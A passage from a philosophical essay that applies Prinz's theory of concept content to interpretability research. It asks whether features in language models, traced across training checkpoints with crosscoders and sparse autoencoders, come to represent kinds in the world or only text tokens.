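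One of their examples shows training narrowing a response instead of broadening it. A feature in the untrained model responds to the text token "firm" in any sense, so its top examples include both "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". A few thousand updates later, most of the examples concern companies, but one is about a firm mattress. In the finished model they all concern companies, mainly law firms. The text token is the same throughout, so the feature must have come to depend on the surrounding words as well.

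### The change near update 1,000

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders to follow features in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They chose 32 of the 154 saved checkpoints, including every one before update 10,000. Most of the features they found fell into two groups. *Initialization features* exist in the untrained model, suddenly weaken and recover around update 128, then slowly fade. *Emergent features* mostly begin to form around update 1,000, after about 2.1 billion training tokens.

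The initialization features respond to particular text tokens, in agreement with Xu and colleagues. More surprisingly, the crosscoder finds few features forming in the first thousand updates, even though the model's predictions improve fastest then. Ge and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual frequencies of single text tokens and of pairs, and both gaps shrank rapidly in this period. The penalty on the predictions fell close to that of a model that knew those frequencies perfectly and nothing else. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model first learns coarse statistics of the text without forming distinct features for them, and that features form once learning more of those statistics would barely improve its predictions.

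If this is correct, it complicates the idea that features start out tied to token statistics, because the model learns those statistics before most of its lasting features form. Learning word frequencies before forming a magazine feature does not make word frequencies a first cause of that feature, any more than learning to crawl before acquiring the concept DOG makes crawling a first cause of DOG.

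However, crosscoders are built to find only sparse features, meaning that few are active at once. The model might store early knowledge in a more spread-out form that crosscoders can't easily separate into features. The absence of new features before update 1,000 therefore partly reflects the method.

The emergent features appear in a rough order. Features that respond to the preceding token arise between about updates 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences, and others that respond throughout a particular kind of context, mostly arise between updates 10,000 and 100,000. Examples include a feature for the colon in "Note:" and one for passages about computers.

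Ge and colleagues also had a language model score 100 emergent features for complexity, from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex). Features that peaked later tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.309. The timing of a feature's peak therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity, and many simple features must peak late and many complex ones early.

The same division between initialization and emergent features appeared in two more Pythia models with different random starts and in a GPT-2 model. It also held with crosscoders trained on different text or on half as many checkpoints. It could not be tested in OLMo or BLOOM, two other model families with public checkpoints, because their earliest checkpoints come too late in training.

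Even Pythia's checkpoints are far apart for this purpose. After update 1,000, they come only once every 1,000 updates. In the toy case of "dog" and "barks", the feature formed in three updates. If a real dog feature took 50, it could form completely between two checkpoints, and the first observable response would already be the result of much learning.

### From "-ans" to nouns formed from verbs

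Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, focused on features that help models with grammar. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion weights each. For Pythia and OLMo, they used test sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

Between 128 million and 4 billion text tokens, the Pythia model's accuracy on these sentences rose from about 50%, which is chance level, to over 90%. Bayazit and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus the finished model at 286 billion. The three early checkpoints correspond to updates 64, 512 and 2,000.

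To find out which features matter for grammar, they estimated what would happen if they switched each feature off. Let

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A feature's *indirect effect* is the value of m with the feature switched off minus its value with the feature on. Suppose that after "The octopi" the model gives "have" a probability of 0.4 and "has" 0.1, so m is about −1.39. If switching off a plural feature made both probabilities 0.25, m would rise to 0, so the feature's effect would be 1.39. A positive effect means that the feature helped the model choose the correct verb.

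Testing thousands of features separately would take a long time, so they estimated the effects from gradients. They then calculated how each feature's effect was divided among the checkpoints:

relative indirect effect at c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints compared)

To check this measure, the researchers switched off the ten most important features for each task one at a time. In Pythia, the measure's correlation with the results averaged 0.945, compared with 0.787 for a measure based on the lengths of the crosscoder's directions. Length is therefore a less reliable guide to when a model relies on a feature for grammar.

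Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by reading the passages that activated them most, without seeing these scores. Some of the results for Pythia are:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion text tokens | 4 billion | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", sometimes within "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
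| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that models go from detecting specific text tokens to detecting broader grammatical classes. The "-ans" feature shows why an early model might rely on text tokens. Many words ending in "-ans" are plural, such as "vans" and "Americans", so a model that prefers plural verbs after this ending will often be right even without a general feature for plurals.

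In a separate comparison of the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion text tokens, Bayazit and colleagues found that a feature for nouns ending in "-ans" had 92% of its effect at the later one. The feature may not have been new at that point, because the checkpoint comes before the change that Ge and colleagues found near update 1,000, and untrained models already respond to individual text tokens. Perhaps the response existed from the start, and training added its effect on the choice of verb. This would closely resemble Dretske's rat, in which a brain state already indicated the light before learning made it cause lever presses. This is only a plausible reading, because Bayazit and colleagues did not include an untrained model.

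The trend also has exceptions. In OLMo, the feature for nouns formed from verbs had an effect only at 4 billion text tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints compared (the others were at 33 billion and 3 trillion). In Pythia, when Bayazit and colleagues compared only the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, a feature for plural nouns that refer to groups of people mattered only at 1 billion. Even in the finished Pythia and OLMo models, some of the features that matter most respond to something as concrete as a line break.

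The OLMo case is less damaging than it looks, because 4 billion text tokens is not very early. By that point the Pythia model had already learned most of the grammar in these tests. But the OLMo case shows that a class of words can matter early and then stop mattering, so the order in Pythia doesn't hold for every model.

A share of 0.00 at 1 billion text tokens shows only that the feature had little effect on these sentences; the feature may still have been present. Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero, so a share of exactly 0.00 can hide a small effect. "Late" is also imprecise, because the feature for nouns formed from verbs could have become important at any point in the 282 billion text tokens between the last two checkpoints.

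Ge and colleagues found a compatible order in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". The features that contributed most to the correct verb changed during training, even though the task stayed the same.

### Is an abstract feature about things in the world?

English speakers formed the nouns "performance", "reaction" and "decision" from verbs, but the things these nouns name have little in common. So when a model goes from a feature for "-ans" to one for such nouns, it has moved from one token to a class of words, not from words to the things they name.

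This is partly because Bayazit and colleagues selected the features with the largest effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb. That choice depends on whether the subject is "dog" or "dogs", but not on whether it is a dog or a cat. A feature for dogs might therefore have been present at 1 billion text tokens and still have had no chance of being selected. Their results provide considerable evidence about when grammatical classes become useful, but almost none about when features for kinds of things in the world appear.

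Some of the selected features come closer to responding to a kind of thing in the world. The feature for "students", "people" and "bloggers" picks out human beings, though only in the plural. The "man" feature responds to "manned aircraft" as well, which contains the letters but need not involve a man. This is evidence that the feature responds to the text token rather than to men, and it has nearly as large a share of its effect in the finished model as at 1 billion text tokens.

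BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, offers a better candidate. One of its features responds to words for a boss or chief in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, a range that no single text token could explain, and it already contributed at 6 billion text tokens. Other early features were narrower, such as one for the word "that" in English alone. By the end of training, BLOOM's languages shared more of the features that mattered most for agreement. But Bayazit and colleagues think the boss feature probably stood out because the noun is common in their test sentences. They did not find it among the most important features at their earliest BLOOM checkpoint, at 550 million text tokens, which again leaves open whether it was absent or just not useful yet.

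The other two studies did not select features by grammar, so their examples are more varied. One emergent feature, which Ge and colleagues call the concept of magazine, responds to *Education Dive*, *Technology Review* and *Religion Watch*, names with no word in common. Xu and colleagues' authentication feature also responds to text tokens that look nothing alike.

But these labels come from reading the passages that activate a feature most, and more than one label can fit. In the examples from Ge and colleagues, the magazine names come after phrases such as "told", "originally published by" and "founding editor of". The feature might respond to names of magazines, or to names in places where English writers tend to put the name of a publication, which is the qua problem again. To tell which, researchers would need to test the feature on passages that have only one of these properties, such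 as a magazine's name in an unusual position, or a baker's name after "founding editor of". None of the three studies ran such a test on features at early checkpoints.

Bayazit and colleagues also found more features they could not interpret at early checkpoints than at later ones, and left many of them unlabelled. The features they could label were disproportionately those that respond to a single text token, which are the easiest to recognise from a list of examples. If an early feature responded to a loose mixture of dogs, cats and prams, a reader might well dismiss it as noise. So the evidence that early features mostly respond to text tokens comes from the features that people could interpret.

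### When is it still the same feature?

Prinz's condition is about what caused a feature to form, so to apply it we need to know which earlier state of the model counts as the beginning of that feature. The feature's direction alone can't tell us, because Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions changed so much around update 1,000 that those before and after it were nearly at right angles. In a space with 768 dimensions, as in the smaller Pythia model, two random directions typically have a cosine only about 0.04 above or below zero, so a feature's old direction was not much better than a random guess at its new one. After update 1,000 the directions kept turning, but more slowly, and they stayed recognisably similar to the final ones.

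Xu and colleagues found that this drift continues in many features after they have *formed*, meaning after they have acquired a stable meaning that lasts to the end of training. Most features' directions became fixed only late in training. A feature can apparently keep responding to the same thing while the model changes how it represents that feature.

A feature whose direction changes during training is quite like Prinz's pale wildebeests example, where the concept was supposed to stay the same while the stored template changed. If we identified features strictly by their directions, a dog feature would become a new feature every few updates, and its first causes would be whatever passages came just before the latest change.

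Identifying features by what they respond to, as crosscoders do, avoids this result, but the number of times a feature seems to begin can then depend on how many features the researchers allow the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long stretches of repeated text, each present during a different part of training. As one disappeared, another took over. When they allowed the crosscoder more features, it divided the same general pattern into still more of these temporary ones.

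If we trace the "firm" feature by descent, as Xu and colleagues do, it began as a response to the text token in every sense, including the one that describes mattresses. If we identify it by what it responds to, the feature in the finished model is a different one, which began only when the response to the other senses disappeared, and the passages that formed it were largely about companies.

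## Do fully trained features covary with kinds in the world or with words?

The finished "firm" feature responds to law firms and no longer to mattresses, so the word "firm" alone can't explain what activates it. Prinz's covariance condition concerns what would activate a concept now, so we can apply it to a finished model even if we don't know how its features began. If researchers have labelled a feature "jaguar", the obvious candidates for what it covaries with are the word and the animal, and four tests can help us decide between them.

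| Test | Example | If the feature covaries with the word | If it covaries with the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind, different words | "the largest cat in the Americas" | inactive | active |
| Same kind, in a picture | a photograph of a jaguar | inactive | active |
| Same word, different kind | "the Jaguar needs a new clutch" | active | inactive, unless by mistake |
| Kind not present | "there are no wild jaguars in Wales" | active | inactive if it signals that a jaguar is there, active if it represents what the text is about |

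For a feature to represent jaguars, Prinz requires that jaguars activate it, so inactivity in the first two tests is evidence that the feature doesn't represent the animal. Activity on the car isn't evidence of that, because the feature can covary with both the word and the animal. The last test is the least decisive, because a person who reads the sentence about Wales also thinks about jaguars.

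### Translations

Most of the evidence on the first test comes from translation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They studied it through a substitute network with 30 million features, which approximates the model's computation. Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. "Small", "petit" and "小" share no text token, so none of the 20 features can depend on a single token.

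That count is weak evidence about features in general, since it covers only features that already looked multilingual. In a more convincing experiment, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "small" in all three languages with the features for "hot" from an English prompt. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. So these features have the same effect on the model's answer in all three languages.

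To see how common such features are, they ran the model on paragraphs about many topics and on French and Chinese translations of them. For each pair of languages they calculated

overlap = (features active on both versions) / (features active on at least one)

If 60 features are active on an English paragraph, 50 on the French version and 30 on both, then 80 are active on at least one version, and the overlap is 30/80, or 0.375. The researchers compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers mostly belonged to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. Haiku's features overlapped more than a smaller model's, and the difference was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, where similar spellings can't be the reason.

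The overlap also grows with the length of the passage. In the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee considered whether this was only because longer passages produce more stray activity. They compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with the first sentences of the French versions, then did the same with the last sentences, which were not longer on average. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, but for unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. The features a sentence activates therefore depend on the text before it, as we would expect if many features respond to what a passage is about.

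A feature that responds to "dog", "chien" and "狗" doesn't covary with a single text token, but it might covary with a list of them, because training could have connected it to each one separately. It would then covary with words for dogs, and it is hard to tell by testing more words whether that differs from covarying with dogs.

### Pictures

People can draw a face in text with punctuation marks or with SVG code, which describes an image with a line for each circle or curve. In the October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar report a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to eyes in both kinds of drawing and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. They had removed any code comments that might have named the parts of the face.

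This one feature does well on two of the tests. An "@", a circle in SVG code and the word "eye" have nothing in common as strings, but all can activate it. The same string also doesn't always activate it, since an "@" has no effect on its own but does after a few slashes and an underscore in the shape of a forehead. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activity disappeared, because the model reads from the top and had not yet reached anything that looked like a head.

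The features also seem to make mistakes. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths responded to the curves of the jowls. After the researchers moved those curves elsewhere in the code, it responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle in roughly the right place. We would naturally call this an error about the collar, and a word detector couldn't make that kind of error. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary. They are a handful of examples, with no count of how many features behave this way.

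Photographs give a more direct test. Templeton (2026) and 25 co-authors trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the autoencoders only on text, but many of the resulting features also responded to images. Anthropic's announcement of the work describes a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also reports that features for people, cities and other things respond to pictures of them. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so its own training must have included them, and these results therefore don't show that text alone taught the model what the bridge looks like.

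It is much less clear how common such features are. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 features in LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that answers questions about pictures, in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*. For each feature, they collected the five images and the five texts that activated it most, and had a larger model describe what each set had in common. They classed 2,291 features as textual, 470 as visual and only 132 as both.

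The last figure depends heavily on the similarity threshold. A feature counted as responding to both images and text if two scoring programs rated its two descriptions at least 0.8 alike. Of the 249 features compared this way, 223 would have passed at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9. The larger model also received the accompanying text when it described the images, and the accompanying images when it described the text, which probably made the descriptions more alike. Still, features that respond to both are a small minority even at the most generous threshold.

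*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a LLaVA model. Its experiment compared the features active when the model defined an object such as a clock, without seeing one, and when it described a photograph of one. The two sets were similar for nearly every class of object. But the experiment took both sets from the model's written answers, so shared words such as "hands" and "numerals" could have produced the similarity on their own. The paper presents the result as a qualitative observation.

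If few features respond to both pictures and text, this may also be a result of the extraction method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard sparse autoencoders tend to learn one feature for zebras in pictures and another for zebras in text, even in models that place pictures and their captions in the same space. A different method found features that respond to both. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) suggests that a model may represent one concept along one direction for images and another for text, which could explain the separate features. If a feature is a single direction, each of these directions fails one of our tests, although the model may connect them. Prinz appeals to a whole file of stored images, which suggests testing such features together.

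### The same words for something else

The "man" feature that Bayazit and colleagues found in the fully trained Pythia model also responds to "manned aircraft", so at least some features of fully trained models covary with a string of letters. Two studies in 2026 tried to find out how common this is.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,000 features from a standard sparse autoencoder for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights. For each feature, they gathered ten passages that activated it strongly, all from different documents. A feature passed if at least six of the ten shared a stable meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. In blind judging, 17.2% passed. A feature with no recognisable pattern also fails, so the other 82.8% are not all word detectors.

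One feature they examined illustrates the third test. It responds to "wait" both when a model abandons a line of reasoning and in sentences with no reasoning in them. The first test gives a similar result. When Wang and colleagues removed the telltale words from passages in which a model changes its plan, standard features detected fewer than 5% of the cases.

They then trained another autoencoder on the same model, this time on its average activity over passages of 32 to 512 text tokens. The new autoencoder's features detected 66% of the cases, and the share of features with a stable meaning rose to 34.8%. The Qwen model itself hadn't changed, so its activity already contained information about changes of plan that didn't depend on particular words, which the standard autoencoder had failed to isolate.

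Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why this might happen. Suppose that passages of reasoning always add activity along one direction, for a cue such as "wait", and also add activity of total size b that spreads at random over n other directions, because people can reason in so many different words. A sparse autoencoder with penalty λ discards any contribution smaller than λ/2. Let u be this cut-off divided by the typical size of the contribution in one direction:

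u = λ√n / (2b)

The expected surviving share of the spread-out activity, measured by squared size, is then at most √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u. When λ is half of b, at most 48% survives for n = 16 and at most 0.3% for n = 144. The cue stays in one direction and is much easier to keep. So a dictionary full of word features can come from a model that represents much more than words.

Ma and colleagues also tested features that other researchers might have labelled "reasoning". In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best separated passages of reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, including features where the effect was small. In the 14 combinations they report most fully,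 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect.

They ran a further test on 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words, and none passed. A language model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but might activate each feature, and it paraphrased the reasoning that activated the feature most. A paraphrase counted against the feature if the feature's activity fell below 5% of the maximum.

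By Prinz's standard, the paraphrases are the more serious counterexamples, because they contained reasoning but barely activated the feature. Passages without reasoning that activate a feature are like foxes that activate DOG, which covariance permits. But a program that keeps searching for exceptions would probably also find dogs that fail to activate a person's concept DOG, perhaps a shaved poodle in a coat. Reasoning is also an unusually hard case because it has no standard vocabulary comparable to "lead" and "kennel" for dogs. The results are a good reason to distrust a label based only on a feature's strongest examples, but a weaker reason to think that a dog feature is really a feature for the word "dog".

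A similar complaint applies to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strongest activity. Philosophers usually treat a concept as either active or not, but a feature's activity varies in strength, so we have to decide how much of it counts as a tokening. The feature is quite specific to the bridge if only strong activity counts, but it also covaries with many other things if any activity does.

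### Rabbits that aren't there

The fourth test has had the least attention, but one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples bears on it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, features for "rabbit" were active, although there was no rabbit and nobody had used the word.

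Features for the rhyme with "grab it" helped activate the features for both "rabbit" and "habit", which suggests that these features concern words the model might write. But when the researchers added the "rabbit" feature while the model was writing another poem, the line ended with "a timid hare". A hare is a similar animal with a quite different name, so this suggests that the feature has some connection with the animal as well as the word. The hare may be an exception, though, because in 25 poems where the researchers added "rabbit" or "green", the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

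In their abstract, Templeton and colleagues also report features that respond both to concrete instances of something and to abstract discussions of it. These features represent a subject and don't signal that an example of it is nearby. That makes them more like a person's concepts than like a smoke alarm, but it also makes their activity weak evidence of any connection with actual rabbits.

### What if English had another word for dogs?

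Even if a dog feature does well on all four tests, its every tokening in a text-only model still passes through some string of characters, such as "dog". This is the chain problem, and Prinz's way of excluding the retinal image seems to apply too. Just as wildebeests could have looked different, dogs could easily have had a different name. Old English speakers generally called them "hund", and their descendants might have kept the word.

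Whether we can rule out the string "dog" as what the feature covaries with depends on what we hold fixed. One option is to keep the trained model's weights and give it text from the other world. If the model was trained only on our English, "my hund is asleep" would probably activate the dog feature weakly or not at all, although a longer passage about barking and leads might activate it more strongly. The string "dog" would still activate the feature, even if people in that world used "dog" for a sort of hat. On this reading, the feature covaries with the string rather than with dogs.

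The other option is to train the model again on that world's text. We can work out the result exactly in a simple case. Let "dog" and "hund" each have one entry in the list of text tokens. Swap the two words everywhere in the training text, swap the random numbers that their entries start with, and leave everything else alone. If S stands for the swap and w₀ for the original starting weights, the new run starts from S(w₀). The penalty depends only on which entry comes next, and the program treats all entries alike, so the first update changes the numbers for "hund" exactly as it previously changed those for "dog". The same holds for each later update, and therefore

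new weights after update t = S(original weights after update t)

The two finished models are the same except that the numbers for "dog" and "hund" are swapped. The direction that responded to "my dog is asleep" in the first model responds just as strongly to "my hund is asleep" in the second. Sentences about dogs still activate the feature, but the string "dog" now has only the effect that "hund" had before.

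Prinz's account of real content favours retraining, since it lets the means of detection vary from world to world. Keeping the weights fixed is like moving the tourist overnight to a world of pale wildebeests without changing her visual template, which can reveal only nominal content. On this account, the strings "dog" and "chien" would belong to the feature's nominal content, not its real content.

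Prinz leaves open what makes a concept in another world the same concept, and the swap helps with this problem. The two features have the same direction, the same starting weights apart from two entries, and matching histories, and we can say so without mentioning what either feature refers to. In a more realistic case, with a different random start and a language that had changed in other ways, there would be no such exact match.

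Nobody seems to have run this experiment with one word, but *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a related one, which compares models retrained on different mixtures of languages. Representations shared between languages formed even when the mixture had no English, or no dominant language at all. These representations therefore seem able to form without the words of any one language, which is what the retraining argument requires.

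But replacing "dog" with "Hund" and retraining can't separate dogs from a certain pattern of neighbouring words, because "Hund" occurs next to "barks" and "lead" in the new text, just as "dog" did in the old one. To separate them, we need to consider a world where dogs themselves are different. If dogs had never barked, people would have written different things about them, and a retrained model would have built its dog feature from other patterns. This rules out any particular pattern as what the feature covaries with, but in all of these worlds some word for dogs still occurs in some pattern. Prinz faces the same difficulty with retinal images.

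### Dogs that act only through writers

A critic could object that the feature covaries with text about dogs rather than with dogs. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, point out that a language model's only "sensory" input is a sequence of integers. A dog sitting beside the computer doesn't activate anything in a text-only model. It can affect the model only if somebody writes about it, and most dogs never have that effect.

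The objection can't rest on the length of the causal chain from dogs to the feature. The feature would stay inactive if there were dogs but no text about them, and text about imaginary dogs would activate it. In the same way, a person's concept DOG would stay inactive if dogs produced no retinal images, and a good hologram of a dog would activate it. If this reasoning showed that the feature is about text, it would also show that DOG is about retinal images.

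Prinz could also appeal to his qualification "other things being equal". A tree behind a wall activates nothing in a person who can't see it, and perhaps a dog that nobody has described to the model is in the same position. But the qualification would then have to cover much more for a text-only model than for people. People see most of the trees in front of them, whereas no dog can activate anything in the model unless someone writes about it.

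Much of this difficulty disappears when a model accepts photographs. A dog in front of the camera can then activate the model's dog feature without anyone describing the animal, much as Judy's standing before the camera produced a picture of her. The features that respond to both text and images are therefore the best candidates for covarying with dogs in Prinz's sense, though researchers have found rather few of them.

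The important difference between eyesight and a text-only model is that the model's link to dogs passes through writers' concepts. Light from a dog forms an image on the retina whatever anyone believes about dogs, but a text about dogs normally exists because its writer already has the concept DOG and uses it. The model's feature can therefore covary with dogs only as well as the writers' concepts do. If the writers had applied "dog" to foxes as well, a model trained on their text would probably have learned a feature for both, however sharply the two animals differ.

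## Does a feature that starts with text tokens stay about text tokens?

A dog feature in a trained model may respond to spaniels and "chien" even though it began as a response to the text token "dog". If so, that token is a candidate for the feature's incipient cause, and Prinz's theory has to combine this origin with what activates the feature now. The table below shows a hypothetical feature with invented response strengths, but each change in it resembles one researchers have seen in real features.

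| Passage | Update 500 | Update 5,000 | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my dog is asleep" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "a hot dog with mustard" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| "the spaniel is asleep" | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| "it barked at the postman" | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

At update 500 the feature responds to "dog" whatever the passage is about. By the end of training it responds to mentions of dogs, even when they are described in different ways, but not to "dog" when it refers to a sausage. Prinz's two conditions give different results depending on how we describe this change.

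| What we suppose about the feature | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| It is the same feature throughout, and its first cause still activates it | the word "dog" |
| The change in what activates it produced a new feature | whatever formed the new feature and still activates it |
| It is the same feature, but its first cause no longer activates it | nothing |
| It has no first cause | nothing, though it still has nominal content |

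### Is the feature still about the word?

If hot dogs had gone on activating the feature at full strength, the word "dog" would meet both of Prinz's conditions, since its occurrences would have formed the feature and would still activate it without exception. The feature's responses to spaniels wouldn't count against this, because covariance doesn't depend on what else activates a concept. They would be mistakes, like the girl's thought that a viceroy is a monarch.

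This is quite convincing for a feature that responds to little more than it did at first. The "man" feature that Bayazit and colleagues found in Pythia still responds to "manned aircraft" at the end of training, and it's natural to say that it was about a string of letters all along. It is less convincing for the dog feature, which would then misrepresent every spaniel, poodle and puppy in the text, even though responding to them presumably helps the model predict what comes next.

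Alice's concept, which widened from Great Danes to dogs, suggests a better answer. Most of the passages that formed the dog feature contained the word "dog", but they also mentioned a dog. With V and H as before, the kinds that activate the feature and the kinds its incipient causes belonged to are:

V = {occurrences of "dog", mentions of dogs}

H = {occurrences of "dog", mentions of dogs, nouns, text tokens}

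We can use Artiga's improved test to choose between the two candidates that appear in both sets. The finished feature activates on mentions of dogs that don't use the word "dog", but not on occurrences of "dog" that don't mention a dog, as in "hot dog". So the feature is about mentions of dogs, and it came to be about them without acquiring a new first cause. If "hot dog" still activated it, both candidates would pass, and the test would not settle which one the feature is about.

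The swap with "hund" also counts against the view that the feature is about the word "dog", because it suggests that the feature doesn't covary with the letters d-o-g. A word can change its spelling, as "shew" became "show", so the letters might be only the appearance by which the feature detects the word. But "hund" looks more like a different word for dogs than another spelling of "dog".

### Is it a new feature?

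On Prinz's account of transformation, a feature that stops responding to hot dogs and starts responding to spaniels may be a new feature. Artiga asks why we should believe in a new concept when nobody intended to create one. A training program has no such intentions, but Prinz's account requires only a change in what activates the feature, and here the change is large. It also seems odd to judge what a finished feature is about by what it responded to at update 500, when the model could barely form a sentence.

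Sally's case differs from a model's, however, because she saw alligators first and only crocodiles afterwards, so her new concept had new kinds of cause. Engineers usually shuffle training text, so a model reads much the same mixture of passages at update 500 as at update 5,000, with spaniels and hot dogs mentioned from the beginning.

The effect of these passages changes during training. Early on, a passage about a hot dog may strengthen the feature's response to "dog" as much as any other passage does. Later, when the model has begun to use the feature to predict barking and leads, the same passage weakens the feature's response to sausages. A passage about a spaniel begins to move the model's activity on "spaniel" towards the dog direction. The incipient causes of the new feature therefore include mentions of dogs that never use the word "dog", and the feature now responds to mentions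 of dogs.

As before, the finished feature is about mentions of dogs rather than occurrences of "dog", whether we say that the old feature widened or that a new one replaced it. In Sally's case, by contrast, the choice between these descriptions decides whether she is right or wrong about every crocodile she sees. But a mention of a dog is still text, and neither description explains how the feature could be about the animals themselves.

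### Could it refer to nothing?

We can also apply the theory more strictly. Suppose we treat it as one feature throughout, because each version grew out of the one before, and count as its first cause only what made a difference to the early updates. Random letters around the word "dog" would have worked just as well, so only the word counts, and H contains only occurrences of "dog". The improved test rules these out because of the hot dog cases, so no candidate is left.

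Artiga allows for this when he writes that the concept in the alligator case "can only mean alligator (if anything)". It isn't absurd that a feature might refer to nothing, particularly in the middle of such a change. But Prinz's condition concerns the kinds a cause belonged to, not which of its properties had an effect. Perhaps only the orange wings made a difference to the girl who formed MONARCH, since a viceroy's wings would have had the same effect. A monarch still led her to form the concept. By the same standard, mentions of dogs led to the dog feature even if only the letters made a difference.

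So a feature refers to nothing only if what formed it and what activates it now have no suitable kind in common. This could be true of some features that Xu and colleagues describe as shifting from one text token to another. If a feature began with "century" and ended with "invoice", and we still counted it as the same feature, we could find little that its first and present causes share beyond being text tokens. Most text tokens don't activate the feature, so the kind "text token" fails the covariance condition.

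### Does it have a first cause at all?

Some features may begin responding before training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. They found about 50 long-lasting features in each model, and about a third of these were already weakly active in the untrained model. If the dog feature was also active before training, it resembles Swampman's concepts in having nominal content but no real content.

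The finding doesn't show that these features already responded to what they respond to now. "Weakly active" means only that a feature's strength was above a tiny threshold on between 0.1% and 1% of the sample, and almost any direction in a random network will be active on something.

A feature can have a first cause even if we can't find it. A man who has forgotten the first dog he ever saw can still think about dogs. Likewise, nobody could list the passages that formed a given feature in a large model, but that doesn't mean the feature lacks real content.

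For our hypothetical feature, the random start could explain at most the response to "dog". The untrained lists of numbers for "dog" and "spaniel" are independent, so only training can have given the two words a shared response. The training text therefore caused the response to "spaniel", even if it didn't cause the feature's earliest response. This gives Prinz some reason to say that the real feature began when the two words came to share a response, and that what existed before was only raw material for it.

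### How do researchers decide that it is the same feature?

Xu and colleagues follow features by descent, briefly retraining each checkpoint's autoencoder on the next checkpoint. In one run on the 410-million-weight Pythia model, they trained the first autoencoder on 300 million text tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. With so little retraining, feature 4,000 usually can't become something unrelated unless the model's own activity changes. By this method, our dog feature is a single feature that began with a text token.

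Even so, Xu and colleagues don't think all of the earliest features can be followed strictly. Two responses that start out distinct can merge, the saved checkpoints may be too far apart, and two autoencoders trained on the same activity can find different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) illustrates the last problem with pairs of autoencoders trained from different random starts on about 200 million samples of activity from the same layer. Only 19.8% of their features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder, meaning a direction with a cosine above 0.9.

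The figure was 30.0% for two autoencoders with the same starting weights that read the data in a different order, and it had fallen during training. So a shared start keeps features aligned at first, but this effect weakens with more training. The short retraining that Xu and colleagues use should protect against this. It may also preserve an old feature that a freshly trained autoencoder would not have found.

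*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a crosscoder instead, because matching separately trained autoencoders is prone to error. But a crosscoder would have to split our dog feature into one for the word and one for mentions of dogs. It could not then show that the feature for mentions of dogs started as a token-level feature, even if the model had built it directly out of the response to "dog".

This limits what we can conclude from the finding that token detectors fade while more abstract features appear. The model may have replaced the token detectors with new features or turned them into the abstract ones, and a crosscoder would produce much the same results in both cases. Bayazit and colleagues warn that it would be easy to mistake features for stable or humanlike concepts.

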